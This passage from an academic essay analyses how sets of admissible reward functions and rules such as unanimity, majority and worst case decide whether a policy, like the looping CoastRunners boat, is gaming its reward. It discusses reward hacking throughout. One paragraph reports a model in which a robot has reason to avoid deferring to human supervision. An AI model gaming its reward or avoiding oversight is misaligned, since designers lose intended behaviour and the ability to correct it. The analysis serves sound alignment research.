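But some people may like leaving things to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added a task to separate the two explanations. Of the participants whose choices didn't fit the standard models, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and a third as if they liked randomising. The rest fitted both. So roughly a quarter of all participants behaved in a way that specifically indicates incompleteness. The two explanations may also overlap, since *Difficult Decisions* reports that behaviour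 that indicates incomplete preferences goes together with deliberate randomisation.

The urn experiments concern uncertainty about facts, but a designer's difficulty with seconds and places is about values. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) comes closer to that difficulty. Its 639 online participants compared gambles whose payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. In 50 comparisons, they could prefer either gamble, rank them exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. In another 50, they had to pick one.

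To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used the first 50 comparisons to estimate what each participant would choose in a question they never faced, and paid the participant according to that estimate. The researchers left out any comparison where a participant couldn't rank the options, so participants had no reason to invent a preference.

Thirty-nine percent of participants said they couldn't rank the options in at least one comparison, but this happened in only about 3 percent of comparisons. When the researchers made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of participants rose to 76 percent. Uncertainty about the facts was not the main cause. Among people who were certain how likely a verb was, 36 percent still reported at least one comparison they couldn't resolve, compared with 43 percent of the others. The share also stayed the same when the experimenters stated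 the probability.

Participants violated transitivity far more often when they had to choose, and gaps in their preferences and indifference could explain about a third of those violations. Ninety-five percent reversed at least one clear preference between the two halves of the experiment. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as hidden incompleteness, but acknowledge that some may be errors or changes of mind. The 39 percent figure is more trustworthy because those participants reported the gap themselves.

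Even that figure combines two different answers. When asked why they had reported a gap, 75 percent of these participants said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and 17 percent said they didn't know how to compare the gambles. People who gave the first answer could have had a definite preference they hadn't worked out, while the second answer sounds more like having no preference. So the experiment shows that people often can't rank even simple options, but it doesn't show that they still couldn't after more thought.

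More data on a designer's choices may not settle whether they fit an incomplete preference. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that testing this is computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations. An observer can also be uncertain about which incomplete preferences somebody has. *Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2025) gives each option an upper and a lower utility and uses aggregate choice data to bound both. For a designer, this would mean several candidate sets of rewards, each a possible description of the designer's indeterminate intent.

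### What forced choices conceal

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually show a person two answers and ask which is better. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how this can hide incomparability. In its example, a person has two utility functions, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, and must choose between options that the functions rank in opposite orders. The person puts weight $w$ on the first function and $1-w$ on the second, but $w$ varies a little around an average $t$ from one choice to the next.

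Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the advantages of $x$ over $y$ under the two functions, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of $w$. The probability of choosing $x$ is then roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1+(1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An observer sees someone who maximises the single utility $t\nu_1+(1-t)\nu_2$ and sometimes makes mistakes.

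In the boat race, the designer might have two values for finishing one place higher, 3 seconds and 12 seconds. Each has an average weight of one half, and the weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.16. The designer then picks the 100-second win over the 90-second third place about 96 percent of the time. The observer concludes that a place is worth 7.5 seconds and treats the other 4 percent of choices as errors. But the designer never held that value, which results from the way the observer asked.

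Benavoli and colleagues argue that this also affects safety. They model a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who may stop it. If the robot is certain of the person's utility and believes that the person makes mistakes, deferring is never its best option. Forced choices therefore give a robot a reason to avoid supervision by someone who is perfectly consistent. If the person can answer "incomparable", no alternative is clearly better than deferring to a rational person. The drawback is that the robot remains undecided whenever its actions are incomparable.

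Their claim that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start" seems too strong. In their model, errors in forced choices appear only when the two utilities conflict, so an analyst could detect incomparability by looking for that pattern. But a person with one utility function and the same pattern of errors would produce identical data, so asking people directly is still better.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) show how to learn from such answers. An expert labels one run as better than, worse than, as good as or incomparable to another, and their method fits a reward with several components to these labels. It treats "incomparable" as more probable the more the difference between the two runs varies across components, for example when one run is much faster and the other much safer. Earlier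 methods usually discard incomparable pairs, although these pairs show where the expert's aims conflict.

But learning from them is harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more components, the fitting problem is not convex for any model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases, so an algorithm may settle on a poor solution. They also assume that the number of components is known. And an expert may call two runs incomparable because the question was unclear or they lacked information. The method treats every such label as a conflict of aims, so a badly worded question would lead it to infer a conflict that the expert doesn't have.

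### An objection from gambles

In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) points out an odd consequence of representing incomplete preferences by a set of expected utilities. A consumer likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. One trade would gain them four apples and lose them two oranges, and another would gain them four oranges and lose them two apples. They have no preference between either trade and their current holdings. A coin toss between the two trades gains one apple and one orange on average, so every utility function in the set favours the toss over their current holdings. Yet the consumer will end up with one of the trades, and they prefer neither to what they have.

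Lederman proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, that rules this out. It requires that if a person strictly prefers one lottery to another, they strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. All plausible theories of complete preferences satisfy it. Lederman proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, which holds for any preferences represented by a set of expected utilities.

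The conflict matters for accusations of gaming. Suppose the baseline boat always finishes second in 95 seconds. The suspect finishes first in 103 seconds half the time and third in 89 seconds the other half. With prices of 3 and 12 seconds, neither result is better or worse than the baseline's:

| Suspect's result | Difference from baseline at $k=3$ | Difference at $k=12$ |
|---|---|---|
| First in 103 seconds | −5 | +4 |
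| Third in 89 seconds | +3 | −6 |
| Average | −1 | −1 |

The suspect does worse on average under both functions, so the unanimity rule would flag it if it earned more written reward. But the designer could watch every race and never see a result they considered worse than the baseline's.

A defender of sets can reply that for each number of seconds a place might be worth, some result is worse. If a place is worth 3 seconds, the slow win is worse, and if it is worth 12 seconds, the fast third place is worse. Negative Dominance requires the same result to be worse at every value, which is demanding when the value is unsettled. The reply resembles supervaluationism, the view that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise.

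AI systems also usually act many times. Over a thousand races, the suspect will finish first and third about equally often, and its overall record will almost certainly be worse than the baseline's at both prices. If the designer cares about the overall record, Negative Dominance no longer rules out the verdict. The objection remains strong for a system that acts once, or whose individual runs matter separately.

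Another way to avoid the problem is to give up independence, as Lederman does, showing that a theory with a weaker version of it is consistent. Manzini and Mariotti have studied a stronger axiom, under which mixing incomparable pairs always produces incomparable lotteries. But Lederman explains that this axiom can prevent a person from preferring a coin toss between a 99-second win and an 89-second third place to one between a 100-second win and a 90-second third place. The first toss is obviously better, so the axiom seems to create a worse problem than the one it solves. Giving up independence is more defensible, but an evaluator who did so could no longer rank policies by comparing their returns under each reward function.

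### One reward for each designer

If several people design a system, the set can contain one reward function for each of them. Leonetti notes that a multi-utility representation can describe a group this way, ranking one option above another only when no member objects. Such a group can have incomplete preferences even when each member's preferences are complete. *Why Not Subagents?*, a forum post, describes a market of traders who each maximise a utility function. Outsiders can't exploit the market, but it doesn't maximise a utility function of its own.

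The formula is the same for a team as for one undecided designer, but the members of the set now represent different people's opinions. For one designer, adding a value of 4 seconds to a set that contains 3 and 12 changes nothing. If the three values belong to three people, the person who chose 4 may deserve a vote. Majority rule therefore makes more sense for a team than for one designer, although a team may have reasons to weight its members unequally.

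Disagreement within the set also means something different for a single designer than for a team. If one designer's readings conflict over a boat, the boat doesn't go against any preference that designer has settled on, but if two designers conflict, one of them may be certain that the boat is doing badly. The unanimity rule would clear the boat in both cases, even though the team could resolve its dispute by voting or bargaining, while the single designer may have to form a new preference.

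Designers can also agree because they are mistaken about what a policy does. One may approve of it expecting it to win, and another expecting it to be fast, when both are wrong. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating each designer's return from the policy's measured visits instead of asking whether they approve. This doesn't prevent strategic answers, because under a unanimity rule any designer can protect a policy by reporting a reward that favours it.

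A team's intent may be what its members agree on rather than the collection of their private wishes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against adding up people's preferences and favours standards that those affected negotiate for a system's role. Suppose the boat's designers agreed that it should finish the race, although one of them privately enjoys watching it score points. A set of private rewards would include that designer's taste for points, so the circling boat could count as acceptable. A set built from the agreement would contain only the different interpretations of what the team agreed.

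## Deciding whether a behaviour is gaming

A policy has one return for each reward in the admissible set. To decide from these returns whether the policy is gaming, an evaluator needs a standard for doing poorly under a single reward and a rule for combining the results when the rewards disagree. A hypothetical version of the boat race shows how much the decision depends on each.

Suppose the designers accept three readings of what they wanted. Reward A values an early finish by any route, B values an early finish on the marked course, and C values finishing but gives some credit for hitting targets. The written reward, as in CoastRunners, is points. One boat drives an ordinary lap, one loops through the same targets forever, and one takes a shortcut outside the markers. The loop and the shortcut both collect more points than the lap. These are their returns, rescaled so that under each reward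 the worst attainable result is 0 and the best is 1:

| Behaviour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lap | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Endless loop | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Unmarked shortcut | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

### What counts as doing poorly

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a definition of hacking needs a threshold. They wouldn't necessarily call it hacking if optimising the written reward led a language model to give mediocre answers that weren't obviously bad. They set the threshold at the base policy's return, because a designer whose trained system falls below it might have been better off using the base policy instead. With the lap as the base policy, the loop does poorly under all three rewards, and the shortcut does poorly only under B.

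*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reaches a similar comparison from the definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which nearly every pair of rewards is hackable when all policies are considered. The paper considers only two policies, the best one under the current written reward and a reference policy. The written and true rewards are then hackable only if they rank those two policies in opposite orders. This definition is much less strict, but its result depends on the reference policy.

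A threshold can also be a share of the best attainable return. Marklund and colleagues describe theoretical work that uses normalised regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy divided by the distance between the best and the worst:

$$\frac{J^*(R)-J(\pi,R)}{J^*(R)-J_{\min}(R)}.$$

In the boat table, regret is 1 minus each entry. If a regret above 0.5 counts as poor, the verdicts are the same as when the lap is the baseline. If the cutoff is 0.25, the ordinary lap does poorly under every reward. Marklund and colleagues object to this kind of standard because a policy can fall well short of the best and still do some good.

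The bottom of the scale also causes problems. Marklund and colleagues imagine someone with a phobia of spiders building a city in the game Minecraft. For them, the worst possible city is one where every structure looks like a giant spider. On a scale that starts there, a landscape of random blocks with no city seems quite good. The same can happen with the boat. Suppose A scores ramming the spectators 100 points below not finishing, and the best finish only 1 point above it. The loop's score under A then rises from 0 to 0.99.

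Some benchmarks for game-playing systems use a policy that acts at random as the zero point. Marklund and colleagues reject that as well, because random actions change almost nothing in some environments and could be disastrous in others. Their own scale runs from $V^{\emptyset}$, the value with no agent deployed, down to $V^{\perp}$, the value of events unrelated to the designer's preferences. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$ if

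$$V \le V^{\emptyset}-\eta\,(V^{\emptyset}-V^{\perp}).$$

In the grid example, $V^{\emptyset}$ is about 7.8 and $V^{\perp}$ is 0, so an agent that earns 3.9 has undone half of the benefit. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls slightly below $V^{\emptyset}$. The scale measures harm, but gaming need not be harmful. For example, a boat that loops in a lagoon may leave the designer no worse off than having no boat.

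An evaluator can avoid naming a baseline by asking whether some available alternative does better than the policy under every admissible reward. If so, that alternative dominates the policy. The lap and the shortcut both dominate the loop, but nothing dominates the shortcut, because it has the highest possible return under A.

To dominate the ordinary lap, a single alternative has to do better under all the rewards. Suppose a careful driver scores 0.5 under A, 0.9 under B and 0.4 under C. The lap is then never the best option, because the shortcut beats it under A and C and the careful driver beats it under B. But neither alternative dominates the lap, so the designers couldn't replace it without first deciding which reward matters more.

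Designers can therefore object strongly to a dominated policy, because they could have had a better one without deciding which reward function they meant. The same objection applies to many policies that are merely clumsy. A near-perfect lap would dominate the ordinary lap, but nobody would call the ordinary lap gaming. To distinguish gaming from clumsiness, the evaluator also has to check that the suspected policy earns more written reward than the policy that dominates it.

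### Putting rewards on a common scale

Rescaling a reward or shifting its zero point doesn't change how it ranks policies, so an evaluator who compares the suspect policy with the baseline under one reward at a time can ignore scale. Scale matters when the evaluator takes an average or minimum across rewards, because both combine numbers from different rewards.

With equal weights, the lap averages 0.60 and the shortcut 0.57. If we multiply A by ten, the lap averages 2.4 and the shortcut 3.6. If we multiply B by ten instead, the lap averages 2.7 and the shortcut 0.9. The rewards therefore need common units before we average them, but they don't need a common zero, because adding a constant to one reward changes both averages by the same amount.

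When a robot judges each action by its worst reward in a sample of reward functions, its choice can depend on where the zero point of each feature is set. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this in the appendix to "Inverse Reward Design" with a robot choosing between two actions. Each action has a list of features, and the zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. Shifting the features so that the second action's are all zero makes that action score zero under every reward. The robot then picks the second action unless the first is better under every reward in the sample. The shift can therefore change the robot's choice even though it doesn't change what anyone wants.

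The boats behave in the same way:

| Zero point | Lap, worst score | Shortcut, worst score | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attainable result | 0.5 | 0.1 | Lap |
| The lap itself | 0 | −0.6 | Lap |
| The shortcut itself | −0.4 | 0 | Shortcut |

Worst-case choice selects the reference policy, which is scored as zero under every reward, unless another policy scores higher under all of them. This biases the choice towards the reference policy, so an evaluator who uses this method should be able to defend that policy as a default.

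Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for their robot. One gives the starting state a value of zero, so a very uncertain robot tries to stay where it is. Another gives zero to the average features of the robot's behaviour in the training environment, so an uncertain robot falls back on what it would have done there. The last subtracts

$$c_i=\log\int \exp\!\big(\theta_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi$$

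from each run's score under reward $\theta_i$, which roughly corrects for how much reward is available in total. The training average worked best. The researchers attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

*MORAL* (2022) normalises differently. It learns a reward for each of several experts, then learns from stated preferences how to weight them. Without normalisation, a reward with very large values could make a single stated preference rule out most of the possible weights, so *MORAL* divides each reward by the absolute return of its expert's policy. This puts the rewards on a similar scale, but the scale depends on where each reward's zero is set. If an expert's policy earns 1 and an alternative earns 0, the gap between them is 1 after division. If we first add 9 to both, the returns are 10 and 9,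 and the gap after division shrinks to 0.1.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives all its rewards the same mean and spread, and notes that the particular values don't affect which policy is best. This is right as long as all the rewards share those values. If one reward had twice the spread of the others, its losses would count double, and a different policy could have the best worst case.

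Every normalisation involves a judgement about how much the rewards matter relative to one another. In the boat table, the distance from worst to best counts equally under A, B and C. Designers who care little about a fast finish but a lot about the boat staying on the course should reject that weighting. Evidence about how each reward ranks policies can't show which normalisation is right, because rescaling a reward doesn't change its ranking.

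### Four rules for combining the results

Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the $i$-th admissible reward, $b_i$ the baseline's return under the same reward, and $w_i$ that reward's weight, where the weights sum to one. Each rule below gives a condition for doing poorly by the designer's intent. Under each rule, a policy is gaming if it meets that rule's condition and earns more written reward than the baseline.

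| Rule | The policy does poorly if |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | $J_i(\pi)<b_i$ for every $i$ |
| Majority | the rewards with $J_i(\pi)<b_i$ have a total weight above 1/2 |
| Expected value | $\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi)<\sum_i w_ib_i$ |
| Worst case | $\min_i J_i(\pi)<\min_i b_i$ |

With the lap as baseline, the loop is gaming under all four rules, whatever the weights. The shortcut divides them:

| Rule | Shortcut, equal weights | Shortcut, weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 |
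|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Not gaming | Not gaming |
| Majority | Not gaming (1/3 against) | Gaming (0.6 against) |
| Expected value | Gaming (0.57 against 0.60) | Gaming (0.38 against 0.64) |
| Worst case | Gaming (0.1 against 0.5) | Gaming (0.1 against 0.5) |

At equal weights, the majority and expected-value rules disagree because only the expected-value rule accounts for the size of gains and losses. The shortcut gains 0.4 under A and 0.1 under C but loses 0.6 under B. If A and C share the remaining weight equally, the shortcut counts as gaming under the majority rule once B has more than half the weight, and under the expected-value rule once B has more than about 29 percent. But the size of the gains and losses depends on how the rewards are normalised. If the shortcut scored 0.3 under B instead of 0.1, its average would be 0.63 and it would no longer count as gaming under the expected-value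 rule, while the majority verdict would stay the same.

When intent is unknown and the weights are probabilities, the total weight of the rewards under which a policy does poorly is the probability that it does poorly by the true reward. A majority rule then works like the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a claim be more likely than not. An evaluator could require 90 percent instead, and a unanimity rule requires certainty. At equal weights, the shortcut has a two-thirds probability of being better than the lap. The expected-value rule still rejects it, because the possible loss outweighs the possible gains. That is a sensible reason not to deploy the boat, but not a good reason to call the shortcut gaming when it is probably what the designer wanted.

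Averaging also loses much of the benefit of using a set. The average return equals the return under the mean reward, so the expected-value rule evaluates a policy with a single function, which may not be one that any designer held. Marklund and colleagues' measure of catastrophe also averages performance over the possible true rewards before comparing it with the reference values. A system that would be disastrous under a few of the possible rewards and excellent under the rest could pass.

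The worst-case rule compares the suspect policy's lowest score with the baseline's lowest score, and these may come from different rewards. A boat that scored 0.55 under all three rewards would pass because the lap's lowest score is 0.5, even though the boat does worse than the lap under A and B. An evaluator can prevent this by subtracting the baseline's return from the policy's return under each reward before taking the minimum. The rule then flags any policy that does worse than the baseline under even one admissible reward.

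### When the rewards disagree

The unanimity rule, as stated above, puts the shortcut in the same category as a boat that beats the lap under every reward. That seems wrong, because one admissible reading counts heavily against the shortcut. Philosophers who study vague language have developed a version of the rule with three verdicts.

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. He invents a word, "nice", and stipulates that numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not. This leaves it undecided whether 14 is nice, and no investigation could settle it. Someone could extend the meaning so that 14 is nice, or so that it is not, and Fine calls both extensions admissible because they respect the original stipulation. On his account, known as supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible way of making it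 completely precise, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither.

We can treat each admissible reward as one way of making the designer's intent precise. "The boat is gaming" is then true of the loop, because the loop does poorly under A, B and C. It would be false of a boat that did poorly under none of them. It is neither true nor false of the shortcut, which does poorly under some but not others. The designers' intent settles the first two cases but doesn't cover leaving the course, much as the stipulation doesn't cover 14.

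This reading suits cases where the designer's intent is indeterminate. If one of the three rewards is the true one and the evaluator doesn't know which, "the shortcut is gaming" is already either true or false, and the evaluator should report that the answer isn't known yet and look for more evidence. When intent is indeterminate, someone has to make a decision, because evidence alone can't settle the question.

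Even with a third verdict, evaluators can't say whatever they like about unclear cases. Fine's account preserves logical relations between such cases, which he calls penumbral connections. His example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of drawing the line makes it both. Similarly, suppose one boat cuts 50 metres off the marked course and another, otherwise identical, cuts 200. It may be indeterminate whether either is gaming. But if the larger cut is gaming under every admissible reward function where the smaller one is, then "if the first boat is gaming, so is the second" is true, and an evaluator can't condemn the first boat and clear the second.

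Many people also find one consequence of this account hard to accept. Suppose a long enough cut did worse than the lap under every reward in the set, but each reward put the limit at a different length. Then "there is an exact length at which cutting the course becomes gaming" would be true, although no particular length would be the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes supervaluationists who assert such a sentence and then add that they don't mean there is a sharp threshold. Fine's explanation is that the length depends on how the vague word is made precise. The boat that wins slowly or comes third quickly, depending on a coin toss, is a similar case, because which of its results is worse than the baseline's depends on how much a place is worth.

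The encyclopedia also reports an objection from Michael Tye. If a sentence comes out true however we make it precise, that shows only that it would have been true if somebody had made it precise. Applied to the loop, the objection is that the boat would have been gaming if somebody had made the reward precise, but nobody did, so it isn't. This matters less for engineering than for a theory of truth, because designers can act on a complaint without deciding on the reward if every acceptable decision would lead to the same complaint.

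An evaluator who adopts the three verdicts must not report the boat as cleared just because an accusation of gaming failed. According to the encyclopedia, a supervaluationist who shows that a statement isn't true has not shown that it is false. To clear the boat, the evaluator must check that it does at least as well as the baseline under every admissible reward, which is as demanding as the test for condemning it.

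### Degrees between true and false

Some philosophers find three verdicts too coarse. If a boat does poorly under 99 of 100 admissible rewards, calling it indeterminate puts it on a par with a boat that does poorly under one. Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, develops a suggestion by David Lewis, Hans Kamp and Dorothy Edgington that a sentence can be determinate to a degree, equal to the proportion of admissible readings on which it is true. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, let the readings have unequal weights, since one may fit the meaning of a word better than another. If $P(e)$ is the weight of reading $e$, the degree of truth of a sentence is

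$$\sum_{e\,:\,\text{the sentence is true on } e} P(e).$$

The degree to which "this policy does poorly" is true is the total weight that the majority rule compares with 1/2. The loop does poorly to degree 1, and the shortcut to degree 1/3 or 0.6, depending on the weights. Unanimity is the limiting case in which the degree is 1, provided every reward has nonzero weight.

Older degree theories calculate the value of a compound sentence from the values of its parts, usually taking the lower value for "and" and the higher for "or". Iacona and Iaquinto illustrate the problem with this using an example from Timothy Williamson. At some point as a man drifts off to sleep, "he is awake" and "he is asleep" have the same middling value, so "he is awake and he is asleep" has that value too. With weighted readings, the compound sentence has a value of zero because it is false on every reading. The weighted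 version therefore keeps Fine's penumbral connections, which he used to argue against the older theories.

However, turning degrees into verdicts can produce a set of verdicts that no single reward supports. Suppose one suspected behaviour does poorly under rewards A and B, another under B and C, and a third under A and C. At equal weights, each counts as gaming under the majority rule, with 2/3 of the weight against it. But "all three are gaming" has degree zero, because no single reward counts against all three. Iacona and Iaquinto discuss a similar case with a lottery, where each ticket will very probably lose but some ticket must win. They accept that a valid argument can lead from highly probable premises to an improbable conclusion. In Williams's system, two acceptable premises do not always support their conjunction. An evaluator reporting on many behaviours should therefore present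 majority verdicts separately and not treat them as a joint description of what the designer wanted.

The weights themselves are a bigger problem. Williams notes that we can simply count readings if there are finitely many, but that it is contentious whether an infinite set has a privileged measure of "relative number". In the boat race, for example, suppose the designer accepts any value from 3 to 12 seconds per place, and we want to know whether finishing third in 90 seconds is worse than winning in 100. It is worse whenever a place is worth more than 5 seconds. If we spread the weight evenly over seconds per place, 78 percent of it counts against third place. If we instead describe the same rewards in places per second, from 1/12 to 1/3, and spread the weight evenly over that range, only 47 percent does. The majority verdict therefore depends on the units we use to describe the rewards,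 even though the set of rewards is the same.

Williams suggests instead weighting each reading by how well it fits the facts that give a word its meaning. For a designer, this might mean giving more weight to rewards that better fit the project's documents and discussions. That seems better than counting, but two careful readers of the same documents could easily disagree over whether B's weight should be 0.4 or 0.6.

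It is also unclear how confident an evaluator should be about an indeterminate case. Williams contrasts two attitudes. Under one, confidence matches the degree of determinacy, so an evaluator would be 60 percent confident that the shortcut is gaming when B has a weight of 0.6. Under the other, which he draws from Hartry Field, anyone who believes the matter is indeterminate should reject both "it is gaming" and "it is not". The first supports a majority rule and the second supports three verdicts. The second seems more accurate for indeterminate intent, because 60 percent confidence suggests that there is an answer and that the evaluator is probably right about it.

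### Admitting the points themselves

So far the set has excluded the written reward, which is points. Someone could argue that it should count as an admissible reading too, since the designers wrote it down. Under this reading, D, the loop scores 1.0 and the lap 0.4.

The unanimity rule no longer classifies the loop as gaming, because the loop now beats the baseline under one admissible reward, D. In Fine's terms, the clearest example of gaming in the table has become indeterminate. The same would happen to any policy suspected of gaming, since a policy has to beat the baseline on the written reward to be suspected at all. The other rules still classify the loop as gaming at equal weights. Three quarters of the weight is on rewards under which it does worse than the baseline, its average is 0.30 compared with 0.55 for the lap, and its lowest score is 0 compared with 0.4. To change that result,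 D would need at least half of the total weight under the majority rule, or about 47 percent under the expected-value rule if A, B and C share the rest equally.

This makes some of the sets built for training unsuitable for a unanimity verdict. A solid cone around the written reward always includes that reward, and a set of rewards that fit the designer's choices includes it whenever points fit those choices too. An evaluator who wants to use unanimity has to leave D out, for a reason that doesn't depend on having seen the loop. OpenAI's researchers had such a reason, because they described the goal as finishing the race and had assumed that earning points would go along with finishing. If the designers of another game had wanted the highest score by any means, D would belong in the set and the looping boat would have done what they asked.

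### Caution and accusation

A designer deciding whether to let a boat take the shortcut and an evaluator deciding whether to call it gaming can use the same set, but they should ask different things of it. The designer has reason to be cautious if

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_0,R)\quad\text{for at least one } R\in\mathcal R,$$

whereas an accusation requires this for all the rewards in the set, or at least for most of the weight. When the set has only one member the two conditions are identical, so work that assumes a single true reward has no need to separate them.

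The difference is reasonable because the two mistakes do different amounts of harm. If the boat avoids a shortcut that the designers would have welcomed, they lose some time in a race. The robot in "Inverse Reward Design" avoids lava on this basis. The same standard would be a bad basis for accusing an agent of gaming. If an evaluator used the shortcut as the baseline, even the ordinary lap would fail, because it finishes later and so does worse under A.

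Adding rewards to the set also has opposite effects on the two decisions. An extra reward can only give the designer more reasons for caution, and it can only make a unanimous finding of gaming harder to reach. A team that wants safe training might therefore add some far-fetched rewards and accept slightly worse performance. If an evaluator later uses that set to judge the trained system, a single far-fetched reward that favours the system will prevent a finding of gaming. For example, once D is added, the loop no longer counts as gaming under the unanimity rule, but a designer choosing by the worst case would still pick the lap, whose lowest score only falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

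In the shortcut case, the designers can therefore refuse to deploy the boat because of B without claiming that it gamed its reward. They can also decide that the markers matter and make the next boat's reward penalise leaving the course. Under the new set, a boat that took the same shortcut might well be gaming. But the first boat was trained before anyone had made that decision, so judging the boat by it would be the kind of hindsight that Großmann warns about.

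## What the rules can and cannot condemn

How an evaluator builds the admissible set can determine the verdict before anyone looks at the behaviour. Five results show when this happens. The test for behaviour that is never optimal and the theorem on hackable pairs of rewards are published. The other three, on including the written reward, on symmetric sets and on enlarging a set, are short deductions from published definitions.

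### When the set includes the written reward

If the written reward is admissible, the unanimity rule requires a gaming policy to do both better and worse than the baseline under that same reward. This is impossible, so no policy counts as gaming, however bad its behaviour. This is why the looping boat no longer counted as gaming once points became an admissible reading.

Leaving the written reward out doesn't always help. Suppose the designer accepts any price from 3 to 12 seconds per place in the boat race, and writes a reward with a price of 7. That reward is a weighted average of the rewards with prices of 3 and 12. A boat that does worse than the baseline at both of those prices also does worse at 7, so it can't have beaten the baseline on the written reward. More generally, the unanimity rule can't condemn anything if the written reward ranks policies in the same way as some sum

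$$\sum_i \lambda_i R_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,$$

of admissible rewards $R_i$.

This seems the right outcome in the seven-second case, because the designer wrote something within the range of what they meant. The rule can return "gaming" only when the written reward departs from every mixture of admissible rewards, as points did in the boat race. An evaluator should first check whether the written reward is such a mixture. If it is, the rule would have returned "not gaming" for any behaviour, so the verdict is no evidence in the system's favour.

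### Sets that are symmetric about the written reward

A majority rule fails in the same way if the set and its weights are symmetric about the written reward, even though it doesn't need every reward to agree. Cones narrower than 90 degrees and sets with a fixed correlation both have this symmetric shape.

In the fixed-correlation set of *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, every rescaled reward has the form $R = r\,R_w+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, with $Z$ uncorrelated with the written reward. Replacing $Z$ with $-Z$ leaves the correlation unchanged, so the set also contains a mirror image of $R$:

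$$R' = r\,R_w-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z.$$

Let $p$ be the suspect's gain over the baseline in written reward, and $z$ its gain under $Z$. The suspect gains $rp+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,z$ under $R$ and $rp-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,z$ under $R'$. The sum of these gains, $2rp$, is positive, so at least one gain is positive and at most one reward in each mirrored pair can count against the suspect. If both rewards in each pair have equal weight, the rewards that count against the suspect have at most half the total weight, so the majority rule can't condemn it. The expected-value rule can't condemn it either, because the average gain, $rp$, is positive. In a cone, the cosine of the angle replaces $r$. It varies from member to member but stays positive below 90 degrees, so the same proof works.

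For example, let $r=0.6$, and suppose the suspect gains 1 standard deviation of written reward over the base policy. Let $\chi^2$, which measures how far the suspect's visits have moved from the base policy's, be 5. The published lower bound on the change in return is

$$0.6\times 1-0.8\sqrt{5-1^2}=-1.0.$$

By symmetry the upper limit is $0.6+1.6=2.2$, so the range is centred on 0.6. If the suspect behaved much more strangely, with $\chi^2=101$, the range would widen to between $-7.4$ and 8.6, but the centre would still be 0.6. Strange behaviour makes the outcome less certain without making it worse on average. (These limits apply only if the suspect stays within situations and actions that the base policy visits.)

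The share of the weight against the suspect can also be misleading. Suppose $\chi^2$ is 5 again and the weight is spread evenly over every possible $Z$. If $Z$ can vary in two independent directions, about 38 percent of the weight counts against the suspect. With three directions the share is 31 percent, and with a hundred it is less than 0.01 percent, because most choices of $Z$ are then almost unrelated to what the suspect changed. The suspect therefore looks better in a larger environment, even without any new information about the designer.

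To condemn a policy by majority, an evaluator therefore needs to know something about the designer's intent that rules out certain rewards but not their mirror images. If $Z$ penalises a boat for catching fire, $-Z$ rewards it for catching fire, and the designers would presumably reject $-Z$. In the earlier example of the beginner's boat, one of the two admissible rewards favoured racing and the other favoured circling, and their average favoured circling. If the designers had said in advance that racing mattered more, only the reward favouring racing would remain, and a boat that always circled would score 0.75 lower than one that always raced.

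Without such knowledge, a symmetric set can't support an accusation, and an acquittal from it means very little.

### Behaviour that no admissible reward favours

A developer who wants to defend a system's behaviour might look for one admissible reward under which that behaviour is the best possible. If such a reward exists, no baseline can beat the behaviour under every admissible reward, so the unanimity rule can't condemn it.

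A behaviour can be optimal under none of the rewards in the set even though no single alternative beats it under all of them. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example with three bets. The first pays 1 if some event happens, the second pays 1 if it doesn't, and the third always pays 0.4. The event's probability is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The third bet is never the best, because one of the others is always worth at least 0.5, but neither of the others beats it at every probability. Choosing between the first two by a fair coin toss does beat it at every probability, because that is always worth 0.5.

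Once we allow such mixtures of options, the two conditions are equivalent for any set that is closed (includes its boundary), bounded and convex (includes every weighted average of its members). Schervish and colleagues proved this in 2003 for options judged under a set of probabilities, and they credit an earlier version to the statistician Peter Walley.

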